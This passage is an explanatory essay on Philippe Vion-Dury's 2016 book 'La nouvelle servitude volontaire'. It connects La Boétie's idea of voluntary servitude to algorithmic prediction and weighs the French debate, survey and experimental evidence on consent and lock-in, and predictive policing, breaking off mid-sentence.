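# Philippe Vion-Dury's "La nouvelle servitude volontaire" (2016): its argument, reception and record

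## What is the book, and what does "voluntary servitude" mean?

*La nouvelle servitude volontaire* (2016) is a book by the French journalist Philippe Vion-Dury. He argues that Silicon Valley companies are pursuing a political project to control individuals economically and socially through algorithmic prediction, and he urges readers to resist its guidance while they still can. The title means "The New Voluntary Servitude", and the phrase "voluntary servitude" comes from a sixteenth-century essay on why people obey tyrants.

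FYP éditions, a publisher in Limoges, released the book in 2016 (255 pages, ISBN 978-2-36405-145-4). Its subtitle, *Enquête sur le projet politique de la Silicon Valley*, presents it as a journalist's investigation, which took several years according to the summary in the French defence ministry's library catalogue. The summary lists health, policing and security, hiring, insurance, and access to information and finance as fields where prediction is spreading. Vion-Dury argues that in all of them it conflicts with principles that modern societies live by, such as equality, privacy and the freedom to choose. The "political project" in the subtitle could mean a plan that executives share and pursue on purpose, or a common direction that similar business models and beliefs produce without any plan.

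Algorithmic prediction means estimating what a person will do, want or cost from data about that person and about similar people. A familiar example is Amazon's list of what other buyers of an item also bought. The data don't need an obvious link to the outcome. Cousin's (2016) review of *À quoi rêvent les algorithmes*, by the sociologist Dominique Cardon, repeats an example in which insurers noticed that customers who buy felt pads for their table legs, to protect the floor, tend to be cautious in general. The insurers can therefore offer these customers lower premiums.

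Profiling goes further by sorting people into categories based on their data in order to treat them differently. Antoinette Rouvroy (2016), in *Le gouvernement algorithmique ou l'art de ne pas changer le monde*, describes lenders who estimate an applicant's risk of default from the share of bad payers who live in the same type of neighbourhood, use the same type of shop or visit the same type of online forum. The lenders don't need to know why these things correlate with unpaid debts, and they leave the applicant's own job and finances out of the calculation.

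### La Boétie's argument

Étienne de La Boétie (1530–1563) was a judge at Bordeaux and a close friend of the essayist Michel de Montaigne. According to the French national library, he probably wrote the *Discours de la servitude volontaire* at 16 or 18. It was published only after his death, in Latin fragments in 1574 and in full in French in 1576. Most of the early editions came from Protestants who wanted to stir up revolt after the St Bartholomew's Day massacre of 1572. Montaigne had meant to print the essay alongside his own, but held it back for that reason. Later readers applied it to the politics of their own time. Harry Kurz, who translated it into English in 1942 as *Anti-Dictator*, had totalitarian governments in mind.

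La Boétie opens *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* (Kurz's translation, 1942) by asking how a million people can suffer under one man who has no power except what they give him. He is not surprised when a people that has lost a war obeys, because force explains its obedience. Fear explains why two men, or possibly ten, give way to one, but it cannot explain why a thousand cities do, so he refuses to call their submission cowardice. Voluntary servitude is the remaining case, in which submission lasts because the people who submit keep supporting it. The idea is therefore narrower than the phrase suggests, since it excludes servitude maintained by force alone.

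Subjects therefore don't need to overthrow the tyrant. He has only two eyes and two hands, like anyone else, and his subjects supply all the others that spy and strike for him. La Boétie compares him to a fire that dies without wood, and to a Colossus that falls under its own weight once someone pulls away the pedestal. The remedy requires no violence and, he insists, hardly any effort: "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed."

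If freedom is so easy to gain, it is hard to see why anyone goes without it. La Boétie's first explanation is custom. Force or deception brings the first generation into subjection. The people of Syracuse, for instance, gave Dionysius command of their army in an emergency, and he returned from his victory as their master. Later generations obey without regret because they have never known anything else. To show the effect of upbringing, La Boétie tells of Lycurgus, the Spartan lawgiver, who raised two dogs from one litter, one in the kitchen and the other in the fields. When he put a bowl of soup and a hare in front of them, the kitchen dog ran to the soup and the other to the hare. A few people never get used to subjection, but under a tyrant they cannot speak or act freely. They do not know of one another, so they remain ineffective however many they are.

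Rulers also use pleasures to win submission. When the Lydians of Sardis rebelled, Cyrus of Persia opened brothels, taverns and public games in the city instead of keeping an army there, and he never again had to use force against them. Roman tyrants handed out wheat, wine and coins to crowds who cheered them for it. La Boétie adds that the crowds were only getting back part of their own property, which the tyrants could not have given them without first taking it.

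La Boétie thinks tyranny rests mainly on a chain of people who profit from it, which he calls "the mainspring and the secret of domination". Guards and archers, in his view, are mostly for show. Five or six men have the tyrant's ear and share his plunder. Six hundred profit under them, and under the six hundred are six thousand more, with provinces to govern or finances to manage. The chain extends to a hundred thousand others, and even millions, until almost as many people gain from the tyranny as would welcome liberty. But the gain is a poor one, because a courtier has to guess the tyrant's wishes in advance and may still lose his fortune and his life to him, whereas a peasant only has to do what he is told.

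### What a critic of digital companies can borrow

Much of this applies easily to digital services. The passage about the tyrant's borrowed eyes fits services that gather information about people from the traces they leave as users. The free wheat corresponds to free services that earn money from their users' data. Custom corresponds to the habits of people who grew up with such services and have little to compare them with. The chain corresponds to the advertisers, sellers and developers who make their living on a platform and would lose out if it fell.

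An early passage of the essay bears even more directly on the question of assistance. La Boétie imagines a people who find a leader of rare foresight and care, and who get used to obeying and depending on him. He does not fault the leader at this stage, but he thinks the habit is imprudent because it moves the leader from a position where he was doing good to one where he may do harm. A critic can make the same argument about predictive services while granting that they are useful.

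The remedy is harder to apply to digital services, since leaving one can mean losing contacts, data or work. Fourneret was already asking in June 2016, in *Existe-il une structure de servitude volontaire dans les technologies de l'information*, whether La Boétie's original sense justifies applying the term to digital technology at all. Others have continued to use it. The political philosopher Thierry Ménissier draws on it in *Vivre libre, quel projet dans la société algorithmique ?* (2021) to describe what weakens freedom in an algorithmic society.

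La Boétie's tyrant is a single, identifiable man. His subjects know whom they obey, and they know his favourites well enough to curse them individually. An applicant refused a loan by a scoring system has no such ruler to identify. The closest case in La Boétie's essay is that of the Assyrian kings, who appeared in public as seldom as possible. The mystery made their subjects more willing to submit, and people feared on hearsay a master they had never seen and could hardly be sure existed. Even so, a king did exist. Vion-Dury's argument also requires a ruler, and he gives that role to the leading figures of Silicon Valley. Other French-language writers of the time were less sure that anyone held it.

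### The French debate of 2015 and 2016

Rouvroy, a researcher at the University of Namur in Belgium, calls the new form of power "algorithmic governmentality", after the philosopher Michel Foucault's term for ways of governing conduct. Law appeals to people's understanding and will, and discipline, in Foucault's account, gets them to internalize norms. Algorithmic government acts on what people might do before they do it. Its method, which Rouvroy calls pre-emption, is to arrange matters so that something possible becomes either certain or impossible. Alerts and prompts set off a reflex before a person has formed a wish. This power works without anyone having to disobey or be punished, and people cannot dispute a norm they cannot detect.

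Insurance is one of her main examples. Insurers have traditionally pooled risk by charging many people a similar price, so that those at low risk share the costs of those at high risk. If data seem to reveal each person's "real cost" in advance, insurers no longer need the pool, and societies can start to do without the solidarity it created.

Rouvroy's worries about insurance and equality are close to Vion-Dury's, but she disagrees with him about politics. She argues that people program algorithms, but the algorithms have no political programme of their own. They optimise whatever state of affairs the data record, just or unjust. If men hold most of the well-paid jobs, a hiring system that learns from this record will favour men. Boston used an app called Street Bump to find holes in the pavement from the movements of residents' phones. Poorer districts had fewer smartphones, so they got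 fewer repairs.

Rouvroy and Vion-Dury disagree less than they first appear to. Rouvroy denies that the algorithms have a programme, but she does think they are powerful tools for neoliberal policies. Vion-Dury attributes a programme to the people and companies behind the algorithms. His claim needs different evidence from hers, because he has to show what Silicon Valley's companies want, or at least that they share a direction. Rouvroy's account could be right even if nobody in California intended what she describes.

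Cardon's *À quoi rêvent les algorithmes* ("What Do Algorithms Dream Of?", Le Seuil, 2015) starts from the calculations, which it divides into four kinds. Audience counters measure popularity by clicks. Google's PageRank measures authority, ranking a page high when many sites link to it and those sites attract many links themselves. Likes and retweets measure reputation. Prediction, the fourth kind, works from the traces users leave, and companies use it to steer what those users do next.

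Cardon also explains why people took to algorithms. Hallé (2016), reviewing Cardon's book in the journal *Gérer & Comprendre* (*À quoi rêvent les algorithmes ?*), takes its central thesis to be that social and technical change became entangled. Algorithms spread in a society that already believed it could count everything, among people whose aspirations no longer fitted paternalistic institutions and mass media. In a passage that Cousin quotes, Cardon likens the change to an escape from group tours and compulsory stops at scenic viewpoints, and traces it to a desire for autonomy and freedom. The escape is only partial, because users who wanted to get away from categories receive suggestions based on their own past and that of similar people, and they do not feel the resulting conformity as a constraint.

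This is perhaps the point in the debate that comes nearest to La Boétie on custom, but Cousin credits Cardon with avoiding the posture of someone who exposes hidden manipulation. Cardon also thinks less of the algorithms than their promoters do. Hallé reports that he finds the data full of noise and the predictions far from always right, and that the algorithms that do work mostly confirm regularities in taste that social scientists already knew. This matters for Vion-Dury's thesis because algorithms that predict people's behavior poorly are also poor at controlling it. The remedies differ accordingly, with Vion-Dury calling for resistance and Cardon proposing audits of how companies have used personal data. Cardon also points to the users, hackers and feminists who already press the large platforms to explain their methods.

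The writer Éric Sadin makes the argument closest to Vion-Dury's. His *La silicolonisation du monde* (Éditions l'Échappée, 2016) treats Silicon Valley as a "spirit" that is on its way to colonising the world. In his account, industrialists, universities and think tanks act as its missionaries, and politicians encourage copies of the valley on five continents. Sadin calls the outcome technoliberalism, a capitalism that uses connected objects and artificial intelligence to profit from people's smallest gestures. Both writers accuse the industry of reaching into all of life, but Sadin objects mainly to private profit and the spread of a creed, and he blames the public institutions that welcomed it. Vion-Dury is concerned with control, and by taking his title from La Boétie he places part of the responsibility on the people who use the services.

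## How does the book connect prediction and convenience with political control?

Vion-Dury describes a world in which algorithms assist people in most areas of life, take charge of them and rate them continuously. He regards Silicon Valley companies as its main architects. Recommending a film or a route home doesn't obviously control anyone, so his argument depends on the steps from help to control.

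### From data to control

The argument linking prediction and convenience to political control has five steps. Some appear in the library summary of the book, and the others are reconstructed to complete the argument.

1. Companies collect data about people. This is a reconstruction, though a safe one, since prediction is impossible without data. The library also files the book under "Web usage mining", the search for patterns in records of what people do online.
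2. Algorithms predict what people will do, want or cost. The summary opens with the spread of such prediction.
3. Services use the predictions to assist, guide and rate people. This is also in the summary.
4. People accept the services because they are convenient. This is a reconstruction, based mainly on the book's title.
5. The companies gain control over what people do. According to the summary, control is what the companies want. How they get it is a reconstruction.

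In the book's argument, convenience makes the servitude voluntary. Yet the summary refers to *injonctions* (orders, or at least strong pressure) to let ourselves be assisted and guided, and obeying an order is different from taking the easy option. Both descriptions can hold if a service becomes harder to refuse as it grows. The first users of a messaging app choose it because it is easy, but once friends and employers expect to find everyone there, newcomers join because staying out is hard. *Le coup de data permanent*, a French legal article, describes this later stage. It treats the services of the web multinationals as indispensable to life in society, and warns that people who rely on the technology rather blindly end up letting it choose for them.

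Assistance can become control because companies usually act on their predictions about people, whereas a weather forecast has no effect on the weather. Hourdeaux (2015), in *L'algorithme n'est « pas un système de prediction mais d'intervention »*, reports Rouvroy's view that algorithms intervene in people's lives and do not simply predict them. For example, a jobs site might predict that a woman will not apply for senior posts and therefore show her only junior ones. She cannot apply for a post she never sees, so the site records a correct prediction. *Le coup de data permanent* warns of self-fulfilling prophecies of this kind, and of norms that people hardly notice.

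Companies can also steer people by rewarding them. *Machines algorithmiques* (2025), on the French academic video platform Canal-U, describes the predictive model as a model of incentives that ends in a form of control over users. Prediction helps because different people respond to different incentives. A company that can estimate who will respond to a discount and who will respond to a reminder at nine in the evening can send each person the one more likely to work.

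It is harder to tell how much control Vion-Dury has in mind. The French word *contrôle* can mean directing people or just checking on them, as in *contrôle d'identité* (an identity check), which is a much weaker claim. A credit agency checks every borrower it rates, but it directs them only if they start to live differently for the sake of their rating. The summary supports both senses, because the algorithms it describes guide people as well as rate them. The rating may itself guide people, since those who know that a score affects their loan have a reason to do whatever raises the score.

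### Six fields and six values

The summary lists six values that prediction goes against: equality, privacy, the freedom to choose, creativity, diversity and the desire for emancipation. It does not match them to the six fields in which prediction is spreading, so the pairings below are inferred.

Policing is the simplest case of harm to equality. Suppose two districts each have 100 offences a year, but police patrol one twice as heavily and so record 20 offences there against 10 in the other. Software that learns from these records will rate the first district as twice as risky. If patrols follow the rating, officers will again record twice as many offences there, and the new data will seem to confirm the old. Desmoulin-Canselier's *L'emprise des algorithmes* (2018) raises the same problem in a review of *The Black Box Society* (2015), by the American legal scholar Frank Pasquale. In this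 account, risk software repeats the inequality of past police checks.

Desmoulin-Canselier also comes close to Vion-Dury's general complaint, writing that societies are gradually giving up principles such as privacy in exchange for current uses of big data. But she thinks algorithms could improve public decisions, and she objects to the opaque way technology and finance companies use them. If secrecy is the main problem, disclosure and regulation could solve much of it. Vion-Dury's objection goes further, because a company could explain its methods completely and still guide people's lives.

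Recruitment and lending carry the same risk of repeating past inequality. They also raise a problem of scale, which affects diversity. A mildly prejudiced program that a whole industry uses does more damage than a single prejudiced manager. An applicant whom one manager unfairly rejects for an unusual career can try another firm, but will get the same answer everywhere if every firm buys the same scoring software.

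Prediction has its clearest benefits in health. A patient who learns of a high risk of diabetes can change diet or have tests early. But an employer could use the same estimate to refuse the patient a job, and an insurer could use it to charge more for cover. The objection here is therefore less to prediction than to how particular people may use it. Privacy is also harder to protect than it seems, because an algorithm can infer an illness someone has never disclosed by comparing their purchases with those of people who have disclosed the same illness.

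In access to information, the freedom to choose, diversity and creativity are at stake. *Le coup de data permanent* describes people enclosed in silos of behaviour, consumption and thought that harm free opinion and pluralism. Whether this is a loss depends on what it is compared with. Someone with a personalised news feed may see less variety than a person who browses a library, but more than a person who reads one newspaper every day. The case about creativity is more speculative. If a service recommends works that resemble what people already like, musicians and writers who want an audience have a reason to imitate existing work.

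The desire for emancipation is the hardest of the six to test. Equality and privacy have legal definitions, so a court can find that a company has violated them, but it cannot measure whether a company has weakened people's wish to be free. La Boétie's point about custom implies that people who had lost this wish would not notice. The claim is therefore difficult to refute, because a critic can treat complaints about digital services as evidence of servitude and a lack of complaints as a sign that it has deepened.

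### How an optional offer ends a pool

Insurance allows a more exact treatment. The following example is an illustration and does not come from the book.

An insurer covers 100 people. Ninety cost it €200 a year each, and the other ten cost €2,200 each. The total is €40,000 a year, so a common premium of €400 covers it. Under this arrangement, called risk pooling, each of the ninety pays €200 more than they cost, and the extra money covers the rest of the ten's costs.

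The insurer now offers a premium of €200 to anyone who accepts a tracking device and turns out to be low-cost. Assume the device is free and always right, and the insurer breaks even. The ten gain nothing by accepting, because the device would reveal what they cost. As low-cost people leave the pool, the insurer spreads the extra €20,000 that the ten cost over fewer people. If *k* people have accepted, each remaining person pays 200 + 20,000/(100 − *k*) euros.

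| People who have accepted tracking | Premium with tracking | Premium without tracking | Price of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | €200 | €400 | €200 |
| 45 | €200 | €564 | €364 |
| 80 | €200 | €1,200 | €1,000 |
| 89 | €200 | €2,018 | €1,818 |
| 90 | €200 | €2,200 | €2,000 |

At first, a low-cost person who dislikes tracking can keep their privacy for €200 a year. Once 89 others have accepted tracking, the same privacy costs €1,818. The insurer has not changed its offer, and tracking is still optional, but each person who accepts makes refusal more expensive for the rest. Refusal also becomes suspicious, because almost everyone who still refuses is high-cost. Once all ninety low-cost people have accepted, the ten high-cost people have to cover their own costs.

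The insurer still pays out €40,000, so the group as a whole has saved nothing. The ninety each pay €200 less and the ten each pay €1,800 more, which moves €18,000 of the cost from the ninety to the ten. A defender of the new prices can reply that the ninety were overpaying before. How convincing this is depends on why the ten cost more to insure. Many people would think it fair to charge them more if they drive recklessly. But if they were born with an illness, the common premium was protecting them from bad luck, and tracking has removed that protection.

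A better defence of tracking is that it might prevent harm. Suppose it helped the ten reduce their costs from €2,200 to €1,700 each. The total would fall by €5,000, but the insurer could keep the pool and share the saving by lowering everyone's premium to €350. Prevention is therefore a reason to track people, but not to charge them separately.

The device does not have to be accurate to have these effects. If everyone accepts it, and it identifies all ten high-cost people but also wrongly flags nine of the other ninety, the nineteen flagged people cost €23,800 in total. The insurer breaks even by charging each of them about €1,253. The nine wrongly flagged people then pay more than six times what they cost. Cardon's doubts about the accuracy of algorithms should therefore give critics only limited comfort. Poor predictions make it hard to steer someone's choices, but a company that sets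 the price can use them without losing money.

The insurer goes from sorting its customers to controlling their conduct when it attaches conditions to the low premium, such as walking 8,000 steps a day or not driving at night. Once the pool is gone, a customer who breaks the conditions pays €2,000 more a year. Most people would obey, whether or not the conditions were good for them.

### Resisting "while it is still possible"

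The summary includes Vion-Dury's call to resist but no specific remedy, such as a law or an alternative kind of service. His call is urgent, which makes sense if resistance becomes harder with time, as it does in the insurance example. Lock-in, where people stay with a service they would rather leave because leaving is too difficult or expensive, has a similar effect.

The example is less encouraging about individual resistance. The last low-cost person still refusing the offer pays €1,818 a year more than if they accepted, and this lowers the premium for the ten only from €2,200 to €2,018. If all ninety refuse together, the common premium stays at €400. But each of them could then save €200 by accepting the offer, and some probably would. La Boétie thought that subjects could free themselves by deciding not to serve, but this works only if enough of them decide at once.

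A law against pricing insurance with tracking data would remove the temptation, but it would also take the decision away from the ninety, some of whom would prefer the cheaper premium. This kind of resistance is political in the ordinary sense because it requires a majority willing to overrule individual bargains, and a reader does not achieve it just by turning down the device.

### Two readings of "political project"

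Nobody in the example needs to want control. Suppose one insurer offers the tracked premium and a rival keeps charging everyone €400. The rival's ninety low-cost customers leave and the ten who stay cost €2,200 each, so it loses €18,000 a year. It has to copy the offer or go out of business, whatever its directors think about solidarity.

The summary's wording favours reading the political project Vion-Dury describes as a deliberate plan rather than a direction the companies share without one. It attributes to the industry a *véritable projet politique global* (a genuine and comprehensive political project) and presents the investigation as revealing it. This fits a plan that someone has kept quiet, because a shared direction is usually visible to anyone who compares the companies.

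Reading the control as deliberate requires evidence of intention. Internal documents or testimony could show that executives had agreed on control as a goal, and joint political spending would support that conclusion. Profitable practices are weak evidence, because the desire for profit explains them just as well. Companies repeatedly giving up revenue to keep their influence over people's conduct would be stronger evidence. The plan would also have to be shared. Regnauld (2026), in *La sommation technologique*, argues that the technology industry is not a homogeneous ideological bloc, which makes an agreement among its leaders less likely but does not rule out a plan among a few of them.

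The reading that involves no plan needs different evidence. If it is right, companies whose owners disagree about politics will still adopt similar practices when they earn money in similar ways. Shared beliefs could strengthen the effect. Pajot (2025), in a study for the French Institute of International Relations, describes most of the elites who run the dominant technology companies as sharing one such belief, technological solutionism, the claim that technology can solve inherently complex social problems. People who share this belief can build similar systems without discussing a plan.

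But Pajot also finds solutionism at the centre of Western governments' security and health policies, and even in the plans of international organisations. Security and health are two of Vion-Dury's six fields. If governments want predictive systems for their own reasons, the project is no longer Silicon Valley's alone, and an insurer in Paris or a police force in Lyon could pursue it independently.

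The reading that requires no plan may be too easy to satisfy. Supermarkets all want people to buy more, and few would call that a political project. The direction in which people are steered has to be political in some further way, for instance because it settles questions that citizens would otherwise settle together. The end of an insurance pool qualifies, since parliaments debate and vote on whether the healthy should help pay for the sick.

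How to resist also depends on which reading is right. If a small group is carrying out a plan, exposing or replacing its members could stop it. But if competition is the cause, any replacements would face the same incentives, and only changing the rules would make much difference.

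## How was the book received, and is the servitude it describes voluntary?

Critics may have discussed the book when it appeared, but press reviews and interviews from 2016 and 2017 are hard to find, so we can't say what French critics praised or disputed, or how Vion-Dury answered them. At the end of 2021, Ménissier cited it in a footnote in the *Revue politique et parlementaire*, beside *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) by the American scholar Shoshana Zuboff. He gives both as examples of work that explicitly connects voluntary servitude with the digital way of life. He doesn't summarise or assess either book, but he considers the idea unsettled, partly because scholars have only begun to describe digital power and partly because the concept of freedom is itself changing.

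The phrase "voluntary servitude" was already in use when the book came out, so later uses of it are poor evidence of the book's influence. Jeannin (2015), writing from the research laboratories of the telephone company Orange, had applied it to the mass collection of personal data in *Surveillance totale ou servitude volontaire ?*. Fourneret's article doesn't mention Vion-Dury and quotes the phrase from another 2016 book, *L'homme nu*, by Marc Dugain and Christophe Labbé, who expected digital technology to make private life disappear.

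### Does La Boétie's concept fit?

Fourneret examines whether writers are justified in borrowing La Boétie's phrase. He finds three elements of the *Discours* in digital life: habit, entertainment and the way some people help to subjugate others.

Habit is the easiest to recognise. People use digital tools at home and at work until they can hardly manage without them, and they stop noticing what has changed. Fourneret's example is the smartphone, which makes its owner constantly reachable and therefore unavailable to whoever is in the room. Entertainment, which like habit involves no violence, includes games and the pleasure of posting flattering pictures of oneself to friends who nearly always respond with praise.

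The parallel with La Boétie's chain of accomplices is looser, because his courtiers knew whom they served and what they got for it. Fourneret points to radio tags the size of a grain of rice, which manufacturers can put in almost any product and which can reveal a buyer's habits without the buyer's knowledge. Data brokers, police forces and courts all have a use for such information, but a shopper who takes home a tagged jacket has not chosen to serve any of them.

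Fourneret stresses above all that users feel in charge. Someone who chooses to book a shared car ride online pays less than the train fare but, in his account, also gives the platform a great deal of information about how they live, which it then sells. Because they make each decision themselves, they conclude that they control the situation, and they don't ask what led them to want the service.

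He also warns against anachronism, because large technology firms are not bloodthirsty tyrants and some of their products help people, such as devices that let doctors monitor heart patients at a distance. He therefore calls digital technology a *pharmakon*, a Greek word for something that can be both remedy and poison, and says the problem lies in how people use it. He proposes education as the solution, including philosophy for future engineers.

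Two of his own observations are hard to reconcile with this conclusion. He grants that nobody forces people to use digital tools, but says the tools are so widespread that using them is practically unavoidable. He also notes that protecting one's data takes technical skill that many people lack. If both are true, better habits can't do very much, and the servitude is less voluntary than the article suggests.

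Ménissier counts five causes of servitude in the *Discours*. Fourneret leaves aside two of them, credulity and the loss of critical sense among people who have no common place to talk. Ménissier sees modern equivalents in rumours, false news and a conformism that online networks encourage. He argues that the networks try to maximise users' attention and comfort, which means keeping away whatever might contradict their opinions.

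Ménissier also asks whether a society pervaded by artificial intelligence is totalitarian, given that it rests largely on its users' consent. He answers that the consent is real but limited, because the law gives users rights while opaque systems leave them with only formal or minimal freedom. People want to be free, but tools meant to free them can make them dependent instead. He offers these ideas as hypotheses and a programme for study, without data.

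### Do people agree to the exchange?

Both philosophers assume that users consent in some sense, and ask why. Survey researchers and economists have tested this assumption, and their work can be used to compare three explanations of why people stay. If people consent for convenience, they should find the exchange fair when someone describes it to them, and accept tracking even when refusing is easy. If they are resigned, they should dislike the exchange but think it useless to object. If they are locked in, they should want to leave but be unable to without losing contacts, data or access. One person can fit all three descriptions, depending on the service.

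The case for consent can rest mainly on desire rather than laziness. Chemillier (2020), in *Les nouvelles servitudes*, reviews *La Société d'exposition* by the American legal scholar Bernard Harcourt. In Harcourt's account, people freely subject themselves to their phones and computers, and contribute to their own surveillance, because the devices transform what they want. Asking people whether they enjoy a service can't refute this. A better test is whether they accept what the company does with their data, since someone may love the service and object to the tracking.

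Joseph Turow and Michael Hennessy of the University of Pennsylvania, with Nora Draper of the University of New Hampshire, put that question to 1,506 American internet users by telephone in early 2015. Marketers often claimed that people knowingly trade data for benefits, and the researchers called their report *The Tradeoff Fallacy*. They offered three versions of the trade:

| Proposed exchange | Share who disagreed |
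|---|---|
| A discount, in return for companies collecting information without the person's knowledge | 91% |
| Free Wi-Fi in a shop, in return for the shop monitoring what the person does online there | 71% |
| Better service, in return for the shop building a picture of the person from data it holds | 55% |

The 91% is weaker evidence than it looks, because hardly anyone will call it fair to have something done to them "without my knowing". The proposition about a shop using its own data to improve its service is more neutral, and only a small majority objected to it. Even so, just 4% of respondents agreed with all three propositions, and the researchers counted 21% as supporters of the trade on a looser definition.

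Yet when the interviewers described a supermarket that gives discounts in return for data on purchases, 43% said they would accept. That is about twice the share who thought such trades fair, and the researchers attribute the difference to resignation. Of the respondents, 84% wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online, and 65% had come to accept that they had little control. The researchers classed the 58% who agreed with both statements as resigned.

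This measure is rather generous, because a person can agree with both statements and be only mildly annoyed, much as someone can want lower taxes and accept that they won't get them. But people who knew more about what marketers do with data were more likely to take the supermarket's offer, which is hard to reconcile with informed consent or with Fourneret's faith in education. If ignorance kept people in the system, those who knew more should have been more likely to refuse.

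Later surveys found much the same mood. In 2023 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, reported in *How Americans View Data Privacy* that 73% of adults felt they had little or no control over what companies did with their data, and 61% doubted that anything they did would make much difference. Draper and Turow had argued in *The Corporate Cultivation of Digital Resignation* (2019) that companies encourage this feeling, for instance by calling a document a "privacy policy" when it mainly sets out how they will use people's data. It is difficult to establish whether companies do this deliberately, but the answer would matter to Vion-Dury's thesis, since a company that profits from people's hopelessness has a reason to maintain it.

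### What people choose when refusing is easy

People often act against the attitudes they report in surveys. Apple created something closer to an experiment in April 2021, when it began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites. Users can refuse with one tap, and apps may not shut them out for refusing. Adjust, a company that measures advertising results for app makers, put the average acceptance rate at about 35% in early 2025.

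So roughly two users in three refused tracking once refusing took no effort. Before 2021 most of them had let it happen, which someone could easily have mistaken for agreement. The remaining third is still too large to dismiss. Some of them may like relevant advertising or want to support a free app, and the consent explanation could be right for them. The two-thirds figure is also an average. Rates vary widely between apps, and app makers can decide when to ask and what to show first.

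The wording and layout of a request can greatly change how many people agree to it. In *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), Christine Utz and colleagues tested cookie notices on more than 80,000 visitors to a German website and estimated that fewer than one in a thousand would agree to tracking by outside companies if every box started unticked. Midas Nouwens and colleagues found in a small experiment for *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020) that removing the refuse button from the first screen raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points. Many visitors just want the notice to go away, so even a very high or very low acceptance rate is weak evidence of what they want. Whoever designs the notice largely determines that rate.

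Fourneret borrows a comparison from the philosopher Matthew Crawford, in which children design a teddy bear on a computer, picking its colours and clothes, but only from options the programmers have already thought of. Apple's prompt is friendlier than most, but Apple still sets the options. In March 2025 the French competition authority fined the company €150 million because the way it had introduced the system made business harder for other firms that depend on advertising. By introducing the prompt, a dominant Silicon Valley company gave users an effective way to refuse tracking, but it also showed how much it could decide on everyone's behalf.

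### When leaving alone is the problem

Refusing tracking is different from leaving a service. Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel and colleagues studied leaving in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students and real money at stake. They first asked how much the students would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. The students wanted an average of $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. Economists would ordinarily treat these sums as the value users get from the product, and a defender of the consent explanation could do the same.

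The researchers then asked about deactivating the accounts of other students at the university along with the participant's own. Users were now willing to pay an average of $28 to be rid of TikTok and $10 to be rid of Instagram, though the same people had wanted to be paid $59 to leave TikTok on their own. Part of that $59 was therefore compensation for being the only person who missed what all the others had seen, rather than for losing the enjoyment of the app.

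The researchers estimate that 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users would be better off if the platform didn't exist, so about half of Instagram's users are not in the trap. The experiment also covers only two social networks and only students, for whom missing out may hurt more than for older people. Search engines and maps don't depend on a user's friends in the same way. The students could also have wanted TikTok gone because they thought it wasted their time, rather than because they objected to prediction or data collection.

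The result nevertheless gives "voluntary" a more exact meaning. The servitude is voluntary for the group but much less so for any one member. No law keeps students on TikTok, and if they all stopped using it, its hold would end at once, as La Boétie promised. But for each student alone, staying is the sensible choice. La Boétie's subjects were in a similar position, since a single peasant who refused to serve would have achieved little except his own punishment. It therefore makes little sense to reproach individuals for their servitude.

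Other critics have replaced La Boétie's idea with a harsher comparison. *Les serfs du numérique* (Darcillon, 2021) reviews *Techno-féodalisme* (2020) by the French economist Cédric Durand, who compares the digital economy's effects on competition and social relations to a new feudalism. A serf was tied to the land and couldn't free himself by resolving to serve no more, so this comparison shifts blame from the people who submit to whoever owns the estate.

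### Monopoly or persuasion?

The writer and campaigner Cory Doctorow makes a related case in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020), a response to Zuboff's book. Zuboff holds that companies use data to modify people's behaviour. Doctorow replies that much of the evidence for this power comes from the companies' own sales talk to advertisers, who want to hear that the advertising works. He thinks most of what looks like mind control has more ordinary explanations. Data help a seller find the few people who already want a refrigerator, and lies work on people who have no better source of information. Tricks that succeed at first wear off as people get used to them.

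Doctorow argues that the companies do have monopolies. Facebook bought Instagram in 2012, so a user who tired of one and moved to the other remained the same company's customer. A search engine that nearly everyone uses can mislead millions with one bad result, without any insight into their minds. Doctorow wants governments to break up the largest firms and let rival services connect to them, so that people could leave Facebook and still write to their friends there. This would directly weaken the trap that Bursztyn and colleagues measured.

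If he is right, the book's argument from prediction to control has a weak middle step. The companies' power would come mainly from people's inability to go elsewhere, and only in small part from accurate prediction. Experiments on whether feeds change opinions bear on his scepticism about persuasion, but the monopoly argument has its own difficulty.

Competition doesn't stop companies from tracking people, and sometimes it forces them to. In the insurance example, the insurer that charged everyone the same price had to copy its rival's tracked premium or lose its low-cost customers. Ten small social networks that all live on advertising could collect as much data as one large one, and there would be ten of them to watch. Doctorow answers that a few very profitable firms can afford to block privacy laws that a scattered industry couldn't, so breaking them up makes such laws easier to pass.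 That is plausible, but it means that the law protects people and competition only helps to get it passed.

Monopoly also doesn't explain why people spend longer on an app than they want to, when they could close it at any moment. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tracked phone use among about 2,000 American adults, paid some of them to cut down and gave some a tool for limiting their own screen time. They estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. An app can have this effect without changing anyone's opinions, so the effect is closer to what La Boétie and Fourneret meant by habit than to the persuasion that Doctorow doubts. A more competitive market might reward the most habit-forming product.

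All these studies concern people who opened an account or walked into a shop. Several of the fields Vion-Dury lists don't offer even that choice. A resident whose street a police program marks as risky has accepted no terms and received no convenience, and a job applicant rejected by software may not know the software exists. Neither can withdraw by closing an account. If their servitude is voluntary at all, it is only because, as citizens, they could vote for a government that forbids these practices.

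## Which of its claims have held up since 2016?

Vion-Dury made three claims: algorithmic prediction would spread, it would steer people effectively, and it would serve a political project. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a police force can buy software that predicts badly, and a service can steer people well only to sell advertisements. Policing, recruitment, news feeds and everyday assistance all offer evidence on the first two claims. The third depends on what the people running the companies want and how free they are to pursue it.

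### Policing

PredPol, a Californian company that renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, sold police forces daily forecasts of where crimes would happen. The American news outlet The Markup examined PredPol's predictions for 38 jurisdictions and found that the software disproportionately directed officers to poorer neighbourhoods and to those with more Black and Latino residents.

The accuracy of the predictions is harder to establish. If officers visit a marked location and nothing happens, the software may have been wrong, or the officers may have deterred a crime. One city, Plainfield in New Jersey, had kept usable records of its patrols. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) excluded predictions for locations that officers had visited and compared the remaining 23,631 with the crimes reported between February and December 2018. Each prediction named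 a type of crime, a police shift and a box about 150 metres across.

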